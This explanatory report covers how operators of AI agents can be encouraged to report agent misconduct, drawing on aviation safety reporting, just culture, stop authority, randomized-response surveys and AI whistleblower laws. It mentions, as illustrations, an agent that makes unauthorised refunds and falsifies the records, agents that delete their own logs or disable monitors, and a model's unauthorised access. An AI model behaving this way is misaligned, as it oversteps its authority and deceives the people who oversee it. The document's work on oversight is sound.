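No one seems to have published a trial of challenge phrases, speaking-up workshops or manager coaching among operators of AI agents, so companies that recommend these methods to operators are relying on results from hospitals, cockpits and ordinary offices.

A large deployer could fairly easily run a trial that randomly assigns its teams to four groups. In the first, operators would learn challenge phrases. In the second, managers would learn to ask about agents and answer every report within a day. The third group would get both kinds of training, and the fourth would get neither. Some weeks later, the deployer would have agents commit the same harmless violation in front of operators in every group, then count how many operators in each group reported it. The agents' logs would show what had been on each operator's screen, which would help provide the objective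 measurement that O'Donovan and McAuliffe found lacking in health care.

The trial would have to be much larger than the one with anaesthetists. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 25 to 40 percent, the company would need about 150 operators in each group. It would probably need more, because people on the same team share a manager and are likely to behave alike. It should also repeat the test after several months, when operators have had time to learn what happens to their reports.

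## Reporting systems that people use

Bienefeld and Grote found that airline crews often stay silent when they feel they should speak up. Yet people in US aviation sent 11,992 reports to one voluntary safety system in June 2026. A first officer who would not contradict a captain in the air may still write a report that evening, and the captain need never know who sent it. The report comes too late for that flight, but it may help later ones.

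### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

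The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The agency recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It soon asked NASA, which knows a good deal about aviation but has no such powers, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

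Anyone can file a report. The June 2026 figures come from NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter:

| Who filed | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 5,792 | 48% |
| Flight attendants | 2,022 | 17% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,896 | 16% |
| Military and others | 1,218 | 10% |
| Air traffic controllers | 432 | 4% |
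| Dispatchers | 343 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 289 | 2% |

The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate part of the form, the identification strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs closer study. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also removes anything in the text that could identify the people involved and eventually destroys the original report, leaving the returned strip as the only proof of who filed it.

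That proof can protect a pilot from a penalty. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and the FAA learns of it from a radar record. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises no fine or licence suspension if the pilot can show that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have become aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes on reports about crimes and accidents with the names attached. The FAA may not use any other report as evidence against anyone, and it wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

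A report in the August 2026 newsletter shows the kind of detail this bargain can produce. A private pilot flying along the California coast called air traffic control at least four times without an answer. The pilot descended to stay below the controlled airspace around Monterey, lost track of its boundaries and spent about a minute inside it. In the report, the pilot admits the navigation error and the poor choice of route, which the pilot might never have volunteered to a regulator. The pilot also mentions that radio reception south of Carmel has been bad for years and suggests where to put a new transceiver. Radar could have shown the FAA the airspace violation, but not the unanswered calls or the pilot's reasoning.

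The protection is less certain in borderline cases. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* describes a pilot who flew into weather that required an instrument clearance without getting one and came close to another aircraft. The pilot reported it properly to ASRS, but the NTSB, which hears appeals in such cases, refused the waiver because the pilot could have foreseen and avoided the weather. The FAA's published conditions for the waiver don't mention foreseeability.

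### How warnings get back to pilots

When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. NASA also discusses some alerts in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" on the pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

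NASA can't order anyone to make such changes. It had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, from over 2.3 million reports.

The newsletter *CALLBACK* takes other lessons directly to the people who fly. It prints reports without names and gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Anyone can also search a public database of selected reports. Over a longer period, reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. This account comes from NASA, which runs the programme and acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

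The United States is still extending this kind of protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA had a new order to protect certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily.

### Just culture

The FAA's waiver is one version of just culture, an approach to discipline that separates honest error from recklessness. People who make honest errors can report them without punishment, while those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk still answer for it. Many organisations add a category between the two for risky habits that have come to seem normal:

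| Behavior | Typical response | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Help the person and fix the cause | An operator approves a payment to the wrong supplier because the screen cuts off the name |
| Risky habit | Coach the person and remove the reason for the habit | An operator approves 200 requests a day without reading them |
| Recklessness | Discipline | An operator removes the agent's spending limit to finish early, knowing that it overspent last week |

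In a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), a general aviation safety group, a former vice president of air traffic services describes employees who could admit unintentional errors without fearing for their performance reviews. Their reports helped managers find risks before an accident.

A reporting system should not forgive everyone who files a report, even though a blanket amnesty would be simpler and would probably bring in more reports at first. Under an amnesty, an operator could take any risk and escape the consequences by filling in a form, and colleagues who had followed the rules would soon resent it.

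It is hard to decide when an operator has been reckless. A common test is to ask whether colleagues with the same training, under the same pressure, would probably have done the same thing. By that test, an operator who approves everything is rarely reckless, since even Anthropic's staff mostly auto-approved code changes. Punishing the one whose approval happened to cause damage would mostly be punishing bad luck. But the test also means that a dangerous practice can become acceptable simply by becoming common.

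Hindsight also makes an error look more avoidable than it did at the time, as the pilot who flew into bad weather may have felt. Operators will notice when a company wrongly treats an honest reporter as reckless. If this happened to one honest reporter in ten, the chance of a penalty would be 0.1, twice the figure that was enough to keep the operator silent in the earlier example. It therefore matters who makes the judgment, and a manager who chose the agent has an interest in blaming the operator.

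### Stop authority

An operator with stop authority may halt an agent without asking permission. The best-known industrial example is the andon cord in Toyota's car factories. An assembly worker who sees a problem pulls a cord above the line or, in newer plants, presses a button. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation.

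Most pulls therefore don't stop anything. The worker is asking for help and doesn't have to be sure the problem justifies a stoppage. The team leader's job includes responding quickly. People pull the cord all the time, so pulling it doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker. El Faro's second mate would have had a much easier decision if a routine signal had brought the captain to the bridge.

Many companies in dangerous industries give workers a written right to stop unsafe work but none of this support. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that using that right can be difficult. Their main point was that stopping depends on the procedures, the social setting and the technical conditions of the job, as well as on the individual's willingness. A worker may be brave enough to stop and still have nobody to call, no agreed way to restart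 and a crew waiting.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), however, found in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that workers often decided to stop. These decisions were mostly about how to do the work rather than about preventing an accident. Rae worked on both studies, so this finding is more a refinement than a dispute. People may pause many times a week to sort out a problem but hardly ever invoke a formal right to stop, and a company that counts only formal stops would miss most of these pauses.

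Weber and colleagues found that a breach of procedure could be a reason to stop, whereas Havinga and colleagues found that procedures rarely led to a stop because they rarely changed the conditions of the work. Both may be right, since a clear breach gives a worker good grounds to object, but most awkward situations don't involve one. Either way, assertiveness training, which Havinga and colleagues describe as the usual remedy, addresses only part of the problem.

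Closing an AI agent's session is usually easy, but stopping the agent is harder when it runs on a schedule and other people are waiting for its output. Suppose a pause costs $200 in delays and the agent might be about to do $50,000 of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 0.4 percent, so the company would break even if 249 of every 250 stops were unnecessary. But the operator would have to explain those 249 unnecessary delays to irritated colleagues. If a manager asks "Was that really necessary?" after each one, the operator will soon start waiting to be certain before stopping the agent.

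### A survey that switches answers

Some people won't name a problem even in a confidential survey, because they fear their answer will leak. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way around this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

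The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly. For the others, the survey system always recorded a "yes" as "yes" but switched 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand. If a supervisor later saw a "yes" beside a worker's name, the worker could say the computer had put it there, and the supervisor couldn't prove otherwise.

The researchers then corrected the totals for the switched answers. These are the increases that remained:

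| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with switching | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats** | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| **Physical harassment** | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| **Sexual harassment** | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The correction is simple. Let t be the true share of people who answer "yes". The system also records "yes" for a fifth of everyone else:

observed share = t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

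t = (observed share − 0.2) / 0.8

If 28 percent of the recorded answers are "yes", then the share of workers who actually said "yes" is t = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.1, or 10 percent. Among 1,000 workers, 100 said "yes" and 900 said "no". The system switched 180 of the "no" answers to "yes", so it recorded 280 "yes" answers in total.

"True" here means what people told the interviewer, and some may still have hidden what happened to them. The protection is also incomplete. In this example, a worker with a recorded "yes" has a 36 percent chance (100 out of 280) of having really said yes, compared with 10 percent for a worker picked at random. The worker can still plausibly deny it, but a suspicious supervisor might need little more evidence.

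Switching also adds noise, which matters in small groups. With 50 people and a true rate of 10 percent, switching each "no" independently could easily move the estimate by 13 percentage points in either direction. The researchers reduced this noise by deciding beforehand exactly which two of every ten responses the system would record as "yes", whatever the person said. In the same group of 50, this would shrink the margin to about 4 points.

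Older methods have respondents randomize their own answers. A respondent might roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2. Frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder tested both approaches in the laboratory. Automatic switching did better than asking directly, though the older methods also worked better than theory predicted.

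About 9 percent of the factory workers who had the switching explained to them got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all answers from this 9 percent as "no", the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers also asked everyone another sensitive question, without switching, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the two groups answered it similarly. This suggests that the switching itself, rather than a general feeling that the survey was safe, made people more candid.

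Two gentler measures had much less effect. Friendly conversation before the questions had no statistically significant effect. Leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor didn't either, apart from a weak sign of more reports of physical harassment. The promise of confidentiality that workers had already received was evidently not enough on its own.

The main drawback is that a recorded "yes" can't justify severe punishment, because some of the accused supervisors have done nothing wrong. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023), by the same researchers, suggests responses such as a training seminar or a more thorough yearly review, with a proper investigation before anyone loses a job. People also have to trust whoever runs the survey to switch the answers as promised.

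The method might suit a question such as "In the past month, did you see an agent break an instruction and not report it?" A false "yes" would do less harm here than in the factory, since it need not accuse anyone. The survey would show the company how much misbehavior goes unreported, but not which agent did what, so it couldn't replace a channel for reporting particular incidents.

### How to read a report count

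The factory experiment also gives a rare measure of how much an official channel misses. Boudreau and colleagues combined workers' direct answers with what they said about using the company's own channels, and calculated that the manufacturer would have heard about threats against 3.7 percent of workers. The survey with switched answers estimated that 13.5 percent had been threatened. For sexual harassment, the figures were 1.9 and 7.7 percent. Official complaints would have covered roughly a quarter of the affected workers in each case.

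The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but found higher rates of detected errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She concluded that the rates reflected "unit members' willingness to report errors" as well as the errors themselves, and that this willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences.

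What nurses said supports this. In a unit with a punitive manager, one who had made a mistake was "made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In more open units, managers talked about their own mistakes. With made-up numbers, the effect might look like this:

| | Actual errors | Share detected | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open unit** | 20 | 80% | 16 |
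| **Punitive unit** | 40 | 25% | 10 |

Anyone who ranked the units by recorded errors would rate the more dangerous one as safer. But the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson could not count undetected errors, so the units with well-liked managers might conceivably have had more real errors.

There is much more data on company hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in them. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, explain that a company with few reports doesn't necessarily have fewer problems, just as a family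 that doesn't hear about a teenager's problems at the dinner table doesn't necessarily have fewer of them.

The link doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. An article by the researchers on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline vendor that supplied the data, says that companies with more active systems were also typically older and more profitable. Such companies may have better managers, who encourage reports and avoid trouble in other ways. The vendor also benefits if its customers believe a busy hotline is a good sign. But the result is strong evidence against treating a high number of reports as proof of a bad company.

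The article adds that many executives had told the researchers their "goal" was to receive no reports. A company can easily end up with no reports by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

A falling count of reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting programme for charter airlines and similar operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, while known rule violations fell from six to none. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the January figure, that flying may have become safer, or that fewer people may have taken part. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation could be the likelier explanation because reports to NASA had stayed high. The full-year total in ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* implies about 168 reports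 a month in the second half of the year, against 179 in the first, so the steep decline did not continue. That fits a seasonal effect fairly well but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Changes in the number of reports sometimes reflect little more than changes in the number of opportunities to report. Reports to NASA fell by 39 percent in 2020, from 107,879 to about 65,700, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is not evidence that flying became safer. By 2023 the count was back above 106,000, and NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be true, but the return of air traffic would also have increased the number of reports.

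A company that doubles its use of agents should expect more reports even if neither the agents nor the operators have changed. Dividing the number of reports by the number of agent runs would correct for this. The resulting rate would still depend on both how often agents misbehave and how willing operators are to report it. To separate the two, the company would need to search the agents' logs for misbehavior or plant a few violations to see whether operators report them.

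### The limits of voluntary reports

Because people choose whether to report, their reports are not a fair sample of what happens. A pilot who suspects radar has recorded a mistake has a strong reason to file within ten days, while one who is sure nobody noticed has much less reason to. Mechanics sent only 2 percent of the reports in June 2026, but this doesn't mean maintenance causes 2 percent of the danger. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

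This objection is serious when reports are used to estimate how often something goes wrong, but it matters much less when they are used to find out that something can go wrong. A single report that two charts disagree is enough for someone to compare them, however unusual the reporter may be.

A popular system also receives many reports that reveal nothing useful. NASA welcomes reports "regardless of how insignificant" an incident may have seemed. If two analysts each spent five minutes on every report, 12,000 reports a month would take 2,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 12 people. NASA keeps the work manageable by sorting every report quickly, combining those about the same event and studying only some in depth. An organisation without analysts to do this could easily leave urgent reports unread behind trivial ones.

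Asking only for serious incidents saves analysts time, but it makes each reporter judge what matters, usually with less information than the analysts have. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 landed safely and might not have thought the incident serious enough to report.

The most damaging weakness is a failure to act on reports. In the August 2026 newsletter, an air traffic controller describes a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on approach to Teterboro, a busy airport near New York. The controller wrote "I am begging, absolutely begging someone" to review the approach, and said controllers had been "screaming about this for years". There may be good reasons for the delay, since the airspace around New York is crowded and moving one route affects others, but the controller didn't seem to know them.

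NASA can't easily tell the controller who sent a warning what became of it. It returns the identification strip and destroys the original report, so it has no record of whom to write to. Its newsletter and public alerts only partly make up for this. A company that keeps reporters' names can follow up with each of them, but it can't promise as much secrecy.

NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, about one for every 343 reports. If an alert were the only useful outcome, p in the earlier inequality would be about 0.003, and hardly anyone would think a report worth the effort. People keep filing partly because the waiver protects them whether or not anyone acts, and because a report that leads to no alert may still appear in the newsletter or the database. Operators of AI agents have no pilot's licence to protect, so unless their employer offers a benefit comparable to the waiver, they will probably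 judge a reporting system mainly by what happens after they file a report.

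## What company policies and laws now protect

Operators deciding whether to speak up have to guess how likely they are to be punished for it. Company policies and whistleblower laws are largely meant to make punishment less likely, but they cover only certain people who report certain problems to certain recipients. A rule can also protect the person who reports a problem without requiring anyone to act on the report.

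Most AI-specific rules concern the companies that develop the most capable models and the worst things those models might do. The problems operators see are usually smaller. Suppose a self-employed support worker handles customer chats for an online shop whose AI agent runs on a large developer's model. The worker sees the agent refund three customers who don't qualify under the shop's policy, then record that it paid them nothing. The agent has broken a rule and hidden it, but nobody is in danger and the shop has lost about $200.

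### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, updated in February 2026, covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a set of public commitments about managing the most severe risks from the company's models. Staff who are unsure about something can raise it informally without starting an investigation. They can also make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline, and choose who receives it. The board gets an update every quarter.

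The informal option is useful because people ask questions more freely when the answer won't set off an inquiry, but it may leave them unsure whether they have reported anything. Letting people choose who receives a report helps when the obvious recipient is involved in the problem.

The policy's main limit is that reports must relate to the RSP. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better protection of insiders at AI companies, noted that an earlier version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said that other policies, not yet public, covered other misconduct and legal violations. The policy now invites contractors to report too, but the same limit applies to them. If an agent read personnel files without permission, that would be misbehavior, but it might not breach a commitment about severe risks.

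The support worker in the example works for a customer of the developer, not for the developer. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address where users of its services can report safety issues. If the shop's agent ran on an Anthropic model, the worker could write to that address, and Anthropic might learn something useful. But Anthropic couldn't stop the shop from ending the worker's contract.

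### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a much wider scope. It applies to employees, interns, the company's "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It bans retaliation against people who report in good faith, and they may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. How OpenAI handles a report depends on whether it concerns misconduct or AI safety:

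| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning** | Conduct that breaks a law or company policy, or endangers people at work | A risk that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| **Where to start** | A manager, HR, Compliance, an anonymous line or several other contacts | Often ordinary discussion at work, with Compliance or the anonymous line also available |
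| **Acknowledgement** | Usually within two business days | No deadline |
| **What happens** | An investigation, if the allegation is credible | A review by Compliance and experts, which is not a formal investigation |
| **News of the result** | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |

Because an agent isn't a member of staff, its misbehavior would normally count as an AI safety concern. An employee who reports a colleague's false expenses can therefore expect an update within a month, but there is no deadline for updating an employee who reports that an agent deleted its own logs.

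OpenAI justifies the difference by saying that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith. This makes sense for a decision such as whether a new model is ready for release, where the review checks that the right people decided with enough information. It makes less sense for the deleted logs, because whether an agent deleted them is a question of fact that someone could investigate.

Contractors may also be unsure where to report AI safety concerns. Under a footnote, members of the extended workforce are to report concerns to their primary employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote is in the section on misconduct, so it may not apply to AI safety concerns, but a cautious contractor could easily assume it does. The report would then go first to a staffing firm that may know nothing about the model and may not want to annoy its client.

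The ban on retaliation covers subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary, because reporting a concern shouldn't protect anyone from fair criticism of their work. But it also gives a resentful manager an obvious excuse for retaliating. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some kinds of misconduct case, but it doesn't mention a similar check after an AI safety concern.

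### Independent assessments

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among companies developing the most advanced AI models. AIWI had evaluated the previous version and given OpenAI its findings, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the older arrangements because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now manages the anonymous line, which may reduce the conflict of interest, although Compliance works for the company too.

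Few published policies are available for comparison. *Call on AI Companies*, which in 2025 launched AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, found that only OpenAI had done so among the six companies it looked at. Anthropic has since published its narrower policy, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published one.

Some companies have described their whistleblowing arrangements in a questionnaire. In the answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), one company says its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If true, this is a strong safeguard, but employees can't rely on a company's own questionnaire answers as they could on a published policy.

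Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of whether AI companies' staff trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and reported that many didn't know, understand or trust their company's system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures." People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried about the subject, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. At the time, none of the major AI companies published data on what happened to the reports they received. Such data would have helped staff judge whether reporting was worthwhile.

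### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines mainly by the very large amount of computing power they use to train a model. It protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The definition depends on a person's job rather than on what they have seen. It could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and a court may have to decide which. An engineer who uses a coding agent to build a billing page would probably not be covered, even after seeing the agent disable a monitor.

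A covered employee may report a serious danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people who can't calculate such a risk will keep quiet.

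California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. This can include violations of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about a developer's safety commitments. The engineer could therefore report that the company had lied about its monitoring, but would have no clear protection for warning about a danger that broke no law. Neither law covers contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee.

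A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. If the developer then punishes the employee, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Contractors don't benefit from this rule, though it would be especially valuable to them because a client can end a contract without giving a reason.

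The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about ten minutes, so the fine is unlikely to deter a large developer. A successful lawsuit by the employee, however, could cost far more.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors. The monthly update helps with employees' sense that reporting is futile, as well as their fear of doing it. A covered employee who hears nothing for two months knows the company has missed a legal duty, and can raise that too.

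### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Both give developers less time than California to report critical safety incidents to the state:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
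| **Whistleblower protection in the AI law** | Covered employees | None | Covered employees |
| **Anonymous channel at large developers** | Required | Not required | Required |

Few incidents count as critical safety incidents. They generally involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, though a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can also qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 probably didn't qualify, since there is no sign that it injured anyone or did damage on that scale.

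The deadlines also depend on people speaking up, because they run from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it has happened. If an operator waits three weeks to tell anyone, the 72 hours may not start until the operator does, unless a court decides that the company knew what its operator knew.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally protected whistleblowers who were employees, contractors or subcontractors, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no whistleblower protection. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 removed it, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment did.

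Even so, contractors in New York have better protection than those in California because of an older law, which has no 50-person threshold. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025) includes self-employed contractors in its definition of "employee". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022), they may tell a supervisor or public body about an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

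The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of a covered employee but provides weaker remedies. It bans retaliation but doesn't include it among the violations that carry a fine. It also creates no right for individuals to sue and lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports under Section 30 from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

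Congress could extend whistleblower protection to more people or take away some of what the states have provided. Senators introduced a bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026) still described it as a bill in February 2026, and its status since then is unclear, so operators can't safely rely on it. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley.

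### The European Union

European law covers more kinds of worker. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the EU AI Act. *Art. 87* of the Act (2024) applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act, and protection against retaliation for these reports began on August 2, 2026. Some countries may be slow to apply the directive to AI, according to the guide. The directive already covered reports about consumer protection, product safety and data protection, according to the law firm Kinstellar.

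The AI Act also places duties on deployers of high-risk systems. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities. The authority requirement is important for operators because a person who must ask permission before stopping a system has little control over it.

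These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of affected uses. A contractor who reports a deployer's breach of the Act is already protected, but many of a deployer's duties won't apply for more than a year.

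The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has an online tool for anonymous reports. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are better than OpenAI's for AI safety concerns. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the tool as for people who work with providers. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it also covers deployers whose systems the AI Office supervises directly. Anyone can use a separate tool to complain about systems within the office's remit, but not anonymously.

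### The hidden refunds

The support worker can fall outside a rule because of who they are or because of what they saw:

| Rule | Covers the worker? | Covers the hidden refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's policy** | No | No |
| **OpenAI's policy** | No | Possibly, as an AI safety concern |
| **California's SB 53** | No | No |
| **California's general law** | No | Only as a suspected violation of the law |
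| **Illinois's AI law** | No | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | No | No |
| **New York's Section 740** | Yes | Only as suspected illegality or a public danger |
| **EU whistleblower directive** | Yes | Only as a suspected breach of EU law that it covers |

The agent's behavior partly resembles what the AI laws are meant to cover, since the agent took money without permission and escaped the control of the shop using it. But it would have to make about 15 million such refunds in one incident to cause $1 billion in damage. Its concealment doesn't count as a critical safety incident either, because the agent deceived the shop rather than the developer and created no catastrophic risk.

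In New York, the worker could argue that false refund records might make the shop's accounts or tax returns unlawful. A court might find that one agent's unauthorised action isn't an "activity, policy or practice" of the shop. The argument would be stronger if a manager learned of the refunds and left the false records in place. The worker's case is therefore weakest at the first report, when a warning would be most useful.

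In Europe, the worker's protection could depend on a detail that has little to do with the refunds. If the agent had altered customers' personal data to hide the refunds, the worker might be protected for reporting a breach of data protection law. New transparency rules also took effect on August 2, 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that they cover AI that interacts directly with people. The worker might therefore be protected for reporting that customers didn't know they were talking to software, but not for reporting that the software had lied to the shop.

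Some of these answers would change if the worker had a different job. A contractor who saw OpenAI's own support agent hide refunds could use OpenAI's policy, but SB 53 still wouldn't cover them. If a staffing firm employed the worker and sent them to the shop, it might be harder to say whose conduct they could report and who must not punish them. If the shop employed the worker directly, California's general law would protect a report of a suspected legal violation, but usually not a report that an agent had only broken the shop's rules.

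None of the AI laws discussed here requires the shop to investigate the three refunds. The worker depends almost entirely on the shop's own reporting rules and the terms of the contract.

### How wide the law should be

Some of this narrowness is deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 was "much narrower than its predecessor", which the governor had vetoed in 2024. A narrow law protects more people than a vetoed one. It also gives developers clearer duties and lets a state office concentrate on the worst dangers. Only about 3 percent of the public complaints about AI agents described earlier involved severe harm, and officials might take longer to reach the severe cases if they had to examine every complaint.

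Limiting the law to large developers also spares small businesses duties they may be unable to meet. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* stresses that the Illinois duties don't fall on ordinary business users. The firm expects the law to affect these users indirectly, through their contracts with AI vendors and their incident response plans. A deployer could use such a contract to require its vendor to accept and answer reports from contractors, although a small business may have little bargaining power.

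The case for protecting more people is stronger. The Institute for Law & AI points out that contractors often test models for dangerous behavior, so they may be the first to see a catastrophic risk. An attorney general can judge a report by its evidence rather than by the reporter's type of contract, even if covered employees are better informed on average. Section 740 and the EU directive show that lawmakers can include contractors without creating a separate system for them.

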